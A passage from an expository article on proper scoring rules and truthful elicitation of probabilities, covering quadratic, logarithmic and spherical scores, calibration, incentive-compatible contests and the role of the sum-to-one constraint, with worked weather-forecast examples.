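# Eliciting truthful predictions, and why scoring objectives need normalisation

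## Reports, scores and the conditions for honest prediction

Truthful elicitation is the problem of rewarding a prediction so that the reporter, the person or system that supplies it, does best by stating what they believe. The usual tool is a scoring rule, a formula fixed in advance that turns the prediction and the later observation into a number. The number may be a payment, a place in a ranking of forecasters, or the quantity that a training procedure increases, so the reporter can be a person, a program or a trained model.

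Much of the early work came from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, described how a forecaster who knows the scoring scheme may end up "playing the system", because it is often easier to predict a forecast's effect on the score than to predict the weather. Brier thought probability forecasts could avoid this problem, and he proposed a score for them. He also required the probabilities for all possible outcomes on each occasion to add up to one, which is called the sum-to-one constraint. Some well-known scores reward honest reports most only when this constraint holds. Without it, an output that carries no information about the weather can get the best score.

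### Belief, report, outcome, score

Take $n$ possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The reporter holds a belief $p = (p_1, \dots, p_n)$, where $p_j$ is the probability it gives to outcome $j$. It then states a report $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, which may or may not be the same as $p$. Later the payer observes which outcome $j$ came about and pays the score $s(x; j)$. At the moment of reporting nobody knows $j$, so the reporter can only average the possible scores, weighting each by its own belief:

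$$S(x; p) = \sum_j p_j \, s(x; j).$$

This is the expected score. The payer never sees the reporter's belief $p$, which enters only through the weights the reporter applies. The task is to choose $s$ so that those weights push the reporter towards $x = p$.

A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief $p$, no report has a higher expected score than $p$ itself. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. These are the definitions in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, and the gap between them matters. A flat fee, the same whatever the reporter says and whatever happens, is proper, since honesty costs nothing. It gives no reason to be honest either. (Usage varies: *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on reasoning under constraints, keeps the word "proper" for the strict kind.)

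The sign convention also varies. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, treat them as penalties, as does most of the more recent literature, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Multiplying a score by minus one converts it from one convention to the other. Every score below is a reward.

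### A forecaster who believes in rain at 70%

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and reports some probability $r$ of rain and $1 - r$ of no rain. The first payment scheme that comes to mind is to pay whatever probability the forecaster put on what actually happened: $r$ if it rains, $1 - r$ if it stays dry. The expected pay is

$$0.7\,r + 0.3\,(1 - r) = 0.3 + 0.4\,r.$$

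An honest report of 70% earns 0.58 on average. But the average score rises in a straight line with the report, so the best report is 100%, which earns 0.70. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that, for any yes/no event, the best report under this linear rule is 100% or 0%, depending on whether the forecaster's belief is above or below 50%. A payer who uses the rule therefore learns very little, because a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 51% will submit the same report as one who believes it is 99%.

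Adding more outcomes does not remove the incentive to misreport. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. She expects to score 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

Now change the payment to the quadratic score,

$$s(x; j) = 2x_j - \sum_k x_k^2,$$

which is twice the number on the outcome that happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the report. (It equals one minus Brier's 1950 penalty.) The squares act as a charge for confidence, and the forecaster pays it whether or not the confidence turns out to be justified. For a 70% report the score is 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it does not, figures that also appear in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). With a belief of 70%, a little algebra brings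 the expected score for any report $r$ to

$$0.58 - 2\,(r - 0.7)^2,$$

which is highest at $r = 0.7$ and nowhere else.

| Reported chance of rain | Linear: rain / dry | Linear: average | Quadratic: rain / dry | Quadratic: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.40 |

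The honest forecaster earns 0.58 under both rules. Brehmer and Gneiting note that an improper score of this kind matches Brier's in the same way for any yes/no event. The payer therefore can't tell whether a rule is proper from what honesty earns alone, and has to compare it with what other reports earn. Of these two rules, only the linear one lets a forecaster earn more by exaggerating.

Every report in the table adds up to one, but the linear rule still fails to secure honesty. The scoring rule must also give forecasters their highest expected score when they report what they believe. The quadratic score does this, and so does the logarithmic score, $s(x; j) = \ln x_j$, which depends only on the probability reported for the outcome that happened. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who reports a 100% chance of rain scores minus infinity if the day is dry.

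### What else honesty depends on

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only an honest report maximises the reporter's average score, but a reporter may care about more than the average. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) considers an analyst who believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and whose pay follows a quadratic rule with a maximum of 100. An honest report pays 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, so a sufficiently cautious analyst will choose it. The payer can reshape the payments to make honesty best again, but only if she knows the analyst's attitude to risk. A training procedure that maximises an average score does not penalise variation in the score, so this problem mostly concerns people.

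The reporter must also be unable to influence the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models forecasts that shift the probability of the event they describe. It shows that, under the quadratic score, the best report is above the forecaster's belief when that belief exceeds one half and below it when the belief is less than one half, even when the forecaster is penalised for deviating from the belief.

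The payer must also see the outcome. When she cannot, proper scoring rules do not apply, as *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) points out, and the usual substitute is to pay reporters by comparing their reports with one another. Each reporter's score then depends on what the others do, so we need some terms from game theory. A strategy specifies what to report for each thing the reporter might privately know. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected score, given the others' strategies. In an equilibrium, everyone plays a best response, so nobody gains by deviating alone. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, call a scheme truthful when honesty is a best response to everybody else's honesty, and dominantly truthful when honesty is best whatever the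 others do. More broadly, a scheme is incentive-compatible when honest reporting is a best choice, given the scheme's assumptions about the others.

A reporter who is scored against an observed outcome with a proper score can ignore what other reporters say. If payment instead depends on comparing reports, each reporter has to consider the others, and honesty may be one of several equilibria, some of which produce no useful information. For example, two reporters paid only for agreeing can both say "yes" to everything and still be paid.

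### Unnormalised reports and trivial outputs

An unnormalised report is a set of non-negative numbers for the outcomes that need not add up to one, such as 7 for rain and 3 for no rain. These numbers can still convey a belief, since anyone can divide them by their total (the normalising constant, here 10) to recover 70% and 30%. But if the payer applies the linear rule to the raw numbers, a reporter who writes 1 beside both rain and no rain earns the full 1 every day.

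That report is a trivial output, one that carries no information about the case at hand. Replacing the linear rule with a strictly proper one would not necessarily prevent it. The definition of strict properness compares the honest report only with other reports that add up to one, so a strictly proper score can still have its maximum at a report that does not.

A trivial output is a problem when it scores at least as well as an informative one, but it can also be an honest report. Brier worked through ten real forecasts from a period when it rained on three days out of ten. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another, and so must repeat the same forecast, does best by saying 30% each time. This scores −0.42, with the sign of Brier's score reversed so that higher is better. Repeating 20% scores −0.44, and the actual, varied forecasts scored −0.19. The constant 30% was therefore the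 honest forecast for someone who knew only how often it rains, and it rightly scored worse than the skilled forecasts.

### Four formulas

Three of the quantities that come up again and again in this subject measure information, and Dawid and Musio derive all three from the logarithmic score. The entropy of a belief $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j.$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is, and it equals the negative of an honest reporter's expected logarithmic score. A belief of 70% in rain has an entropy of about 0.61. With two outcomes, entropy ranges from 0 for certainty to a maximum of about 0.69 for an even chance.

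The Kullback-Leibler divergence from a belief $p$ to a report $q$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

Under the logarithmic score, a reporter who believes $p$ but reports $q$ loses this much on average. The loss is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. The forecaster who believes 70% and reports 90% loses about 0.15 on average.

Mutual information concerns two uncertain quantities, $X$ and $Y$, say the answers of two reporters to the same question:

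$$I(X; Y) = \sum_{x, y} p(x, y) \ln \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The fraction compares how often a pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the two reporters answered independently. The result measures how much one answer reveals about the other. It is zero if either reporter always gives the same answer.

Softmax is a recipe rather than a measure. A neural network usually computes an arbitrary real number $z_j$ for each outcome, and softmax turns these into probabilities:

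$$x_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Taking the exponential of each number makes it positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. Raw values of 0.85 for rain and 0 for no rain become roughly 70% and 30%.

### Where normalisation can enter

The most familiar place to impose normalisation is the report itself. A payer can refuse any list of probabilities that does not add up to one, or a model's designer can add a softmax at the end, which prevents the model from assigning probability one to every outcome at once. Softmax still allows trivial outputs. A network can produce the same 70% for every day of the year, and only the score can make that a poor choice.

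Normalisation can also apply to a model of what another source will observe. *Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) uses startup companies as its running example. The two sources of information are a company's features and a survey of amateur investors, and nobody yet knows whether the company will succeed. Suppose the survey comes back either "good" or "bad". A model of the survey might give these results probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for companies that will succeed, and 0.3 and 0.7 for those that will fail. Each pair satisfies the conditional sum-to-one constraint, which requires the probabilities of all possible observations to add up to one for each hidden label. The probabilities of a single observation need not add up to one across labels, and here the two for "good" add up to 1.1. A forecast of success together with such a model yields a probability for the survey result,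 which the payer can score immediately because she already has the survey. Constraining the forecast alone would not be enough, since the numbers in the survey model also affect the score.

The last place for normalisation is the baseline that the payer subtracts from the score. The word has a looser sense here, since nothing has to add up to one. The baseline sets the zero point so that empty agreement earns nothing. In the simplest version, which Kong and Schoenebeck trace to earlier work by Dasgupta and Ghosh, the payer pays two reporters for their agreement on the same task minus their agreement on different tasks. Reporters who always say "success" agree just as much across different companies as on the same one, so they earn nothing. The product $p(x)\,p(y)$ in the formula for mutual information has the same function.

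Subtracting a baseline that the reporter cannot influence leaves a proper score proper, but rescaling the result may make it improper. Meteorologists often quote skill scores, which subtract the score of a reference forecast and then divide by the gap between the reference score and that of a perfect forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The gap depends on the weather that occurs, so dividing by it makes some outcomes count more than others, and a forecaster can improve their expected score by shifting the forecast towards those outcomes.

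## Why proper scoring rules make honesty optimal

A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so earns 0.58 on average under both the linear rule and the quadratic score, but only the quadratic score makes honesty her best choice. A graph shows why, with her belief in rain on the horizontal axis and her expected score on the vertical axis. For a fixed report, the expected score traces a straight line because the belief enters it only as a weight. Under the quadratic score, the line for a 70% report runs from 0.02, when she is sure of a dry day, to 0.82, when she is sure of rain.

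For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against the forecaster's belief $p$ is a straight line. An honest forecaster reports $p$, so her expected score is on the line for that report. Across all beliefs, these honest scores form the curve $G(p) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and rises to 1 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

The linear rule has the same curve as the quadratic score but different lines. Its line for a 70% report runs from 0.30 to 0.70 and crosses the curve at 70%. For beliefs just below 70%, the line is above the curve, so a forecaster who believes 60% expects to score 0.52 by reporting honestly and 0.54 by reporting 70%. Under the quadratic score, the 70% line touches the curve at 70% and stays below it everywhere else, so nobody with a different belief gains by reporting 70%.

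### Tangents to a convex function

A scoring rule is proper when the line for each report is a tangent to the curve of honest scores. A curve that never falls below any of its tangents is convex, meaning that it bends upwards or runs straight. With more than two outcomes the curve becomes a surface and the lines become planes, and the score takes the form

$$s(x; j) = G(x) + \langle \delta_j - x, \nabla G(x) \rangle.$$

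Here $\delta_j$ is the report that puts all its probability on outcome $j$, $\nabla G(x)$ is the list of slopes of $G$ at $x$, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The payment for outcome $j$ is the height of the tangent plane to $G$ at the report, measured above the corner where $j$ is certain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* calls this the Savage representation, after the statistician Leonard Savage.

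By the theorem, a score built this way from a convex $G$ is proper, and every proper score can be built this way from some convex $G$. The score is strictly proper exactly when $G$ is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight segments.

For the first half, we average the formula over a belief $p$, which gives $G(x) + \langle p - x, \nabla G(x) \rangle$, the height at $p$ of the plane tangent to the surface of $G$ at $x$. Because $G$ is convex, this height is at most $G(p)$, which is the expected score for reporting $p$ honestly. For the second half, we start from any proper score and let $G(p)$ be the highest expected score available to someone who believes $p$. For each fixed report, the expected score is linear in $p$, so $G$ is convex because it is the maximum of a family of linear functions. Since the score is proper, reporting $p$ achieves the maximum at $p$, so each report's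 plane touches the surface at that report and never rises above it.

John McCarthy stated the result in 1956, and it took half a century to reach its present form. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, proved and generalised it. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) explains that Savage's version, also from 1971, covers only scores that take finite values. This excludes the logarithmic score, which is minus infinity when an outcome happens to which the report gave zero probability. Gneiting and Raftery allow that value, and they extend the theorem from finite lists of outcomes to general ones such as temperatures.

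### What a misreport costs

The expected loss from reporting $x$ while believing $p$ is the vertical gap between the surface and the plane:

$$D_G(p, x) = G(p) - G(x) - \langle p - x, \nabla G(x) \rangle.$$

Plotting an honest forecaster's expected score against the probability she believes gives a convex curve. If she reports a different probability, her expected score lies on the tangent to the curve at her report. The gap between the curve and this tangent, measured at her true belief, is the expected score she loses by misreporting, and is called a Bregman divergence. Suppose she believes 70% but reports 90% under the quadratic score. An honest report would give her an expected score of 0.58. The tangent at 90% has height 0.82 and slope 1.6 there, so its height at 70% is 0.50. Exaggerating therefore lowers her expected score by 0.08.

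Bregman divergences behave somewhat like squared distances, but they can be asymmetric. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% loses 0.15 on average compared with reporting honestly, while one who believes 90% but reports 70% loses 0.12.

### Three standard scores

Each of the standard scores comes from the formula with a particular choice of the convex function $G$. The easiest way to find the slopes is to extend $G$ to lists that need not add up to one and differentiate there, as *Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences* (2015) does for the quadratic and spherical scores.

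For the quadratic score take $G(x) = \sum_k x_k^2$, the function plotted above. Its slopes are $2x_k$, and the formula gives

$$s(x;j) = \sum_k x_k^2 + 2x_j - 2\sum_k x_k^2 = 2x_j - \sum_k x_k^2.$$

For the logarithmic score take $G(x) = \sum_k x_k \ln x_k$, which is the entropy with its sign reversed. The slopes are $\ln x_k + 1$, so

$$s(x;j) = \sum_k x_k \ln x_k + (\ln x_j + 1) - \sum_k x_k \ln x_k - \sum_k x_k = \ln x_j.$$

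The last step uses the sum-to-one constraint, because the stray 1 cancels only if $\sum_k x_k = 1$.

The spherical score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to psychology, comes from setting $G$ to the Euclidean length of the report, $G(x) = \lVert x \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2}$. The slopes of $G$ are $x_k / \lVert x \rVert$, so the formula reduces to $s(x;j) = x_j / \lVert x \rVert$. Misreporting lowers the expected score by $\lVert p \rVert (1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the belief vector $p$ and the report vector $x$.

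All three scores reward honesty, but they differ in which errors they penalise most. The last two columns give the average loss of a forecaster who believes the event has a 70% chance of happening. Each score has its own units, so losses are comparable only within a row.

| Score | Convex function | Loss from misreporting | Reports 90% | Reports 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | sum of squares | squared distance | 0.080 | 0.080 |
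| Logarithmic | minus entropy | Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.154 | 0.082 |
| Spherical | length | length of belief × (1 − cosine of angle) | 0.033 | 0.054 |

In this case the logarithmic score penalises overconfidence more than timidity, the spherical score does the reverse, and the quadratic score penalises both equally. An honest forecaster can ignore these differences, but they matter when comparing forecasters whose probabilities are imperfect, because two strictly proper scores can rank them differently, even with unlimited data.

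One way to choose a proper score is by the forecast's intended use. Dawid and Musio show that, for virtually any decision problem, scoring the forecaster by what the decision-maker would gain from acting as if the report were true gives a proper score. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether the chance of rain exceeds some threshold, so the score from that single decision is proper but not strictly proper. Conversely, a theorem by Schervish, restated by Gneiting and Raftery, shows that a proper score for yes/no events can be written as a weighted combination of scores from such threshold decisions. The weight at threshold $q$ is the curvature of $G$ there. The quadratic score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights them by $1/(q(1-q))$, which is very large near 0 and 1, so it suits decisions that depend on whether a rare event has a chance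 of one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

### The same argument for auctions and other mechanisms

Very little in the proof depends on probability. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) considers anyone who holds private information $t$, reports $t'$, and receives a payoff that is linear in $t$ (plus a constant) for each fixed report. If honesty is always best, the honest payoff is again a maximum of straight lines, and therefore convex.

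A buyer's private information in a sale is what she would pay, just as a forecaster's is her belief. Suppose a shop charges 10 for an item. A buyer who values it at $t$ gains $t - 10$ by buying and nothing by leaving, so her best payoff is 0 for $t$ up to 10 and then rises with slope 1. This payoff is convex in $t$, and its slope at each valuation is the probability that she gets the item. Myerson characterised truthful sales by these two properties in 1981.

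Frongillo and Kash prove that even if a payer knows beliefs come from a restricted family, excluding beliefs from the interior of the set yields no new scoring rules, because any score that is proper on the remaining beliefs extends to one that is proper on all their mixtures. They also show that a score is proper everywhere if it is proper in a small neighbourhood of every belief.

### Why only the logarithmic score looks at one number

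The quadratic and spherical scores depend on the whole report, including the probabilities given to outcomes that did not happen. The logarithmic score ignores those probabilities, and statisticians call scores with this property local. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only local proper score, up to a positive multiplier and an added constant for each outcome. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) credits this result to Bernardo.

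A short argument, for smooth scores, shows why. Suppose outcome $j$ pays $f_j(x_j)$. The reporter chooses $x$ to maximise $\sum_j p_j f_j(x_j)$ with the $x_j$ adding up to one. At the best report, moving a sliver of probability from one outcome to another must gain nothing, so $p_j f_j'(x_j)$ has to be the same for every $j$. Honesty is best only if this holds at $x = p$:

$$p_1 f_1'(p_1) = p_2 f_2'(p_2) = p_3 f_3'(p_3) = \dots$$

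If we hold $p_1$ fixed and shift probability between outcomes 2 and 3, $p_1 f_1'(p_1)$ does not change. Since $p_2 f_2'(p_2)$ equals it, that cannot change either, even though $p_2$ does. Hence $p f_2'(p)$ is constant. The same holds for the other outcomes, so each function must have the form $f_j(p) = c \ln p + a_j$.

The argument fails for two outcomes, because $p_2 = 1 - p_1$ cannot change while $p_1$ is fixed. Any score for a yes/no event is therefore trivially local.

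Forecasters disagree about whether locality is a virtue. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues that every evaluation should include the logarithmic score, partly because non-local scores can produce what he calls "unfortunate" evaluations. For example, suppose the first of three outcomes happens. A forecaster who reported 50%, 25% and 25% gets a quadratic score of 0.625, while one who reported 55%, 45% and 0% gets only 0.595, despite having given the actual outcome a higher probability. Du also notes that changing the forecast variable to another smooth scale doesn't affect which forecasts the logarithmic score ranks higher, but may affect the rankings from the non-local scores he examined.

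On the other side, Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have wanted scores that give credit for near misses. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, a forecast concentrated at 20 was better than one concentrated at 35, and a local score cannot register that. The logarithmic score also has a weakness when contestants submit probability densities for data that take only certain values. They can pile enormous density on exactly those values, a problem that surfaced in a 2005 forecasting challenge held in Southampton. Du's case for always reporting the logarithmic score is persuasive for a short list of distinct outcomes. For quantities like temperature, distance matters to most users, and the logarithmic score alone would miss it. (A looser notion of locality, which also lets the score depend on the slope of a density, admits further proper scores that matter for models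 with an unknown normalising constant.)

### Calibration and the constant forecast

People often judge forecasts by calibration instead, checking whether it rained on about 70% of the days when the forecaster said 70%. But a forecaster can be calibrated without any information about individual days. If it rains on 30% of days, saying 30% every day gives perfect calibration. Gneiting and Raftery say such base-rate forecasts are "calibrated by construction" but often lack sharpness, by which they mean concentration on particular outcomes.

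Proper scores measure calibration and something else besides. Group the days by the forecast given. Let $w_k$ be the share of days in group $k$, $r_k$ the forecast, $o_k$ the observed frequency of rain in the group and $\bar o$ the frequency over all days. The average Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, splits into

$$-2\,\bar o(1-\bar o) \;+\; 2\sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar o)^2 \;-\; 2\sum_k w_k (r_k - o_k)^2.$$

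The first term is the uncertainty of the weather, which no forecaster controls. The second is resolution, or how well the forecasts sort days into wetter and drier groups. The third is the penalty for miscalibration.

Consider 100 days, with rain on 30 of them. Fifty mornings are cloudy, and it rains on 25 of those days. The other 50 mornings are clear, and it rains on 5 of those days. One forecaster never looks outside and always says 30%. A second looks outside and says 50% on cloudy mornings and 10% on clear ones. A third also looks outside but exaggerates, saying 70% and 0%.

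| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | −0.42 |
| 50% or 10% | −0.42 | +0.08 | 0 | −0.34 |
| 70% or 0% | −0.42 | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.39 |

The constant forecaster gets nothing from the resolution term. Calibration does not distinguish her from the second forecaster, and it ranks her above the third, whose exaggerated forecasts are still more useful than hers. Waghmare and Ziegel give the same decomposition for proper scores in general, replacing squared distance with the score's own divergence. For the logarithmic score, the resolution term is the mutual information between forecast and weather, which is about 0.10 for the two forecasters who look outside and zero for any constant forecast.

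Measured calibration can also reward a forecaster for lying. Suppose she is paid more for a lower calibration error, measured as the average daily gap between her forecast and the frequency of rain among all days given that forecast. On Monday the chance of rain is 50%, and on Tuesday rain is certain. If she honestly says 50% and then 100%, Monday is the only day in the 50% group, so its gap is 0.5 whether or not it rains, and her average error is 0.25. But if Monday is dry, she can reduce her error to zero by saying 50% again on Tuesday, because the 50% group then contains one dry day and one wet day.

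In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the existing measures they examined for day-by-day forecasting were all far from truthful, and designed one under which honesty is optimal up to a constant factor. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) removed the remaining incentive to misreport when all the forecasts come in one batch. Their measure splits the forecasts into two groups at a threshold and averages the calibration error over thresholds. These measures make calibration safer to reward, but with plenty of data, a forecaster who always says 30% still passes as well calibrated if the event happens 30% of the time. Rewarding informative forecasts therefore requires a score that also measures resolution.

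### Paying for the effort of finding out

So far the forecaster has known her belief without effort. Looking outside takes effort, and the payer may want the score that gives the strongest incentive to do it. Properness alone does not determine which score that is. Multiplying a proper score by ten keeps it proper and makes every piece of information worth ten times as much to the forecaster, so there is no best score without a limit on payments. Even with limits, choosing the score with the highest expected payment would not work, because it would select a flat fee at the upper limit, which does not reward effort.

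Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu, in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), therefore fix a range for the payments and maximise how much more an informed forecaster expects to be paid than she would by reporting her prior, the belief she held before doing any work. This means finding the convex curve $G$ that rises most, on average, when the belief moves away from the prior.

In the same weather example, suppose payments must lie between 0 and 1. The prior probability of rain is 30%, and looking outside changes it to 50% or 10% with equal chance. A quadratic score that uses the full range pays $1 - (1-r)^2$ if it rains and $1 - r^2$ if it stays dry, where $r$ is the reported probability of rain. The forecaster's expected payment is 0.79 without looking and 0.83 with looking, a gain of 0.04.

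For a yes/no event, their optimal curve is a V with its point at the prior. In this example, the forecaster is choosing between two bets. If she reports more than 30%, she scores 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. If she reports less, she scores 3/7 if it stays dry and 0 otherwise. When she believes the chance of rain is exactly 30%, both bets have an expected score of 0.30. After looking outside, she expects to score 0.50 on cloudy mornings and about 0.39 on clear ones, which is on average 0.14 more than if she hadn't looked. If the effort of looking is equivalent to losing 0.10, she will look under the V-shaped rule but stay in bed under the quadratic one.

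The V-shaped rule has straight arms, so it is proper but not strictly proper, and a forecaster who believes 50% loses nothing by saying 90%. The payer must also know the prior to place the V's point. Mixing in a small amount of the quadratic score makes the rule strictly proper but slightly weakens the incentive.

### When the forecaster cares about something else

The theorem assumes that the reporter maximises her expected score. A cautious forecaster, like the analyst who preferred a safe payment to a higher average one, does not. If the payer knows how she values money, the payer can correct for this exactly. Suppose her satisfaction equals the square root of the payment. If she is paid her 0-to-1 quadratic score, she reports about 65% when she believes 70%. If the payer instead pays her the square of that score, her satisfaction equals the score itself, so honesty is optimal again. People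 may also weight probabilities unevenly when they choose between gambles, and *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that the payer then has to know how they weight them too. Under a score tailored to how they value money, people report the distorted weights, and the payer has to work back from these to the belief.

Prizes cause a different problem. Suppose two forecasters both believe in rain at 70%, and a single prize goes to whoever has the better quadratic score on the day. If both are honest they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one of them says 71%, she wins whenever it rains, which she believes will happen 70% of the time. A contest pays for being ahead, and a forecaster gets ahead by differing from her rivals in the likelier direction. Witkowski, Freeman, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, replace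 the ranking with a lottery. For one event with $n$ contestants and scores between 0 and 1, contestant $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(1 + s_i - \text{average score of the others}\Bigr).$$

These probabilities add up to one, and contestant $i$ can influence only her own score, so she does best by maximising its expected value. The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses.

Finally, the report may determine which outcome is observed. A company asks an expert how likely two projects are to succeed, carries out the one she rates more likely, and scores only her forecast for that project. She believes that project A has a 50% chance and project B a 10% chance. If she reports honestly, the company picks A and her expected quadratic score is 0.50. If she reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the company picks B, and her expected score rises to 0.82 because B's outcome is easier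 to predict. She therefore gains by steering the company to the worse project, even though the score is strictly proper for each project taken separately.

*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) showed that honesty is optimal again if the company gives every project some chance of selection and divides the score by the probability of selecting the chosen project. The selection probability then cancels out of the expert's expected payment, which becomes the sum of the two expected scores, whichever project the company prefers. If the company gives the less favoured project a 5% chance, it will sometimes have to carry out a project it expects to fail, and must then pay twenty times the usual score.

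## What happens when reported probabilities need not sum to one

If the payer accepts any list of non-negative numbers, an honest report has to earn more in expectation than every other list, including those that do not sum to one. Whether it does depends on which of the three standard scores the payer uses. Suppose a forecaster believes the probabilities of sun, cloud and rain are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows her expected earnings from reporting those numbers, reporting 1 for every outcome, and reporting ten times her honest numbers.

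| Score | Honest (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | All ones (1, 1, 1) | Ten times honest (7, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.802 | 0 | 1.501 |
| Quadratic | 0.54 | −1 | −43.2 |
| Spherical | 0.735 | 0.577 | 0.735 |

If the payer uses the logarithmic score and caps each entry at one, a report of all ones earns the maximum of 0, whatever the forecaster believes and whichever outcome occurs. An honest report earns less unless it gave that outcome a probability of one. Without a cap, there is no best report, because multiplying every entry by any $c$ greater than one raises the score by $\ln c$. A forecaster can write a million beside each outcome and earn 13.8 without giving the payer any information about the weather.

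The quadratic score has no such problem. Its expected value for a report $x$ is

$$\sum_j p_j^2 - \sum_j (x_j - p_j)^2,$$

so any departure from the belief lowers it, including a departure in the total. Brier required forecasts to add up to one, but his own score would have rewarded honesty most without that rule.

The spherical score falls between these cases. It is the same for (7, 2, 1) as for the honest report, and the same for (1, 1, 1) as for a forecast of one third for each outcome. The forecaster therefore neither gains nor loses by inflating all her numbers by the same factor.

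### The price of a larger total

To see what the constraint does for the logarithmic score, suppose the forecaster maximises $\sum_j p_j \ln x_j$ over reports that add up to one. The standard method introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price on breaking the constraint:

$$\sum_j p_j \ln x_j - \lambda \Bigl(\sum_j x_j - 1\Bigr).$$

At the best report, the derivative with respect to each $x_j$ is zero, so $p_j / x_j = \lambda$, or $x_j = p_j/\lambda$. The reports and the beliefs each sum to one, so $\lambda = 1$ and $x = p$.

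The multiplier measures how much the forecaster would gain from a looser constraint. If the payer let her report a total of 1.01, she would raise every entry by 1% and gain about 0.01. This price is the same for every belief, which is convenient for a payer who does not know the belief. For the quadratic and spherical scores the price is zero, since a forecaster who is already reporting honestly gains nothing from a slightly larger total. (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, attach a multiplier in the same way to the requirement that a continuous density integrate to one.)

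The payer can therefore drop the constraint and charge the forecaster 1 for every unit of total she reports:

$$s(x; j) = \ln x_j - \sum_k x_k + 1.$$

The final 1 cancels the penalty on a report that sums to one, so such a report gets the ordinary logarithmic score. The derivative of the expected score is now $p_j/x_j - 1$, which is zero only at $x_j = p_j$, even though reports need not sum to one. The honest report still scores −0.802 on average, while all ones scores −2.00 and ten times the honest report scores −7.50. This works only if the penalty is 1 per unit of reported probability. If it is 2 per unit, the forecaster's best report is half her true probability for each outcome.

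Applying the tangent construction for proper scores to $G(x) = \sum_k x_k \ln x_k$ gives the same formula. Its last two terms cancel when the probabilities must sum to one.

*Graph-based Composite Local Bregman Divergences on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Kanamori and Takenouchi, 2016) defines $G$ on all lists of positive numbers, which explains the whole table. The quadratic score's $G$, the sum of squares, curves upwards in every direction, so its tangent at any list lies strictly below it at every other list. The spherical score's $G$, the length of the list, is straight along any ray from the origin, so a list and its positive multiples receive the same score. The penalised logarithmic score also has a strictly convex $G$. The usual logarithmic score, which has no penalty, does not follow the tangents when the total differs from one.

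### Divergence between lists with different totals

Under the ordinary logarithmic score, the expected score a forecaster loses by misreporting is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from belief to report. This divergence can be negative when the report sums to more than one. For the belief (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the report (1, 1, 1), it is −0.80, so the forecaster's expected score is 0.80 higher from reporting all ones than from reporting the belief.

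The extension to unnormalised lists $f$ and $g$ adds the difference in their totals:

$$D(f \,\|\, g) = \sum_j f_j \ln\frac{f_j}{g_j} + \sum_j g_j - \sum_j f_j.$$

Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-Normalising the Likelihood* that this quantity is never negative and is zero only when the two lists are identical. For a forecaster with belief $p$, it equals the expected score lost by misreporting under the penalised logarithmic score.

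Their proof separates two kinds of error. If a report $x$ has total $t$, the loss is

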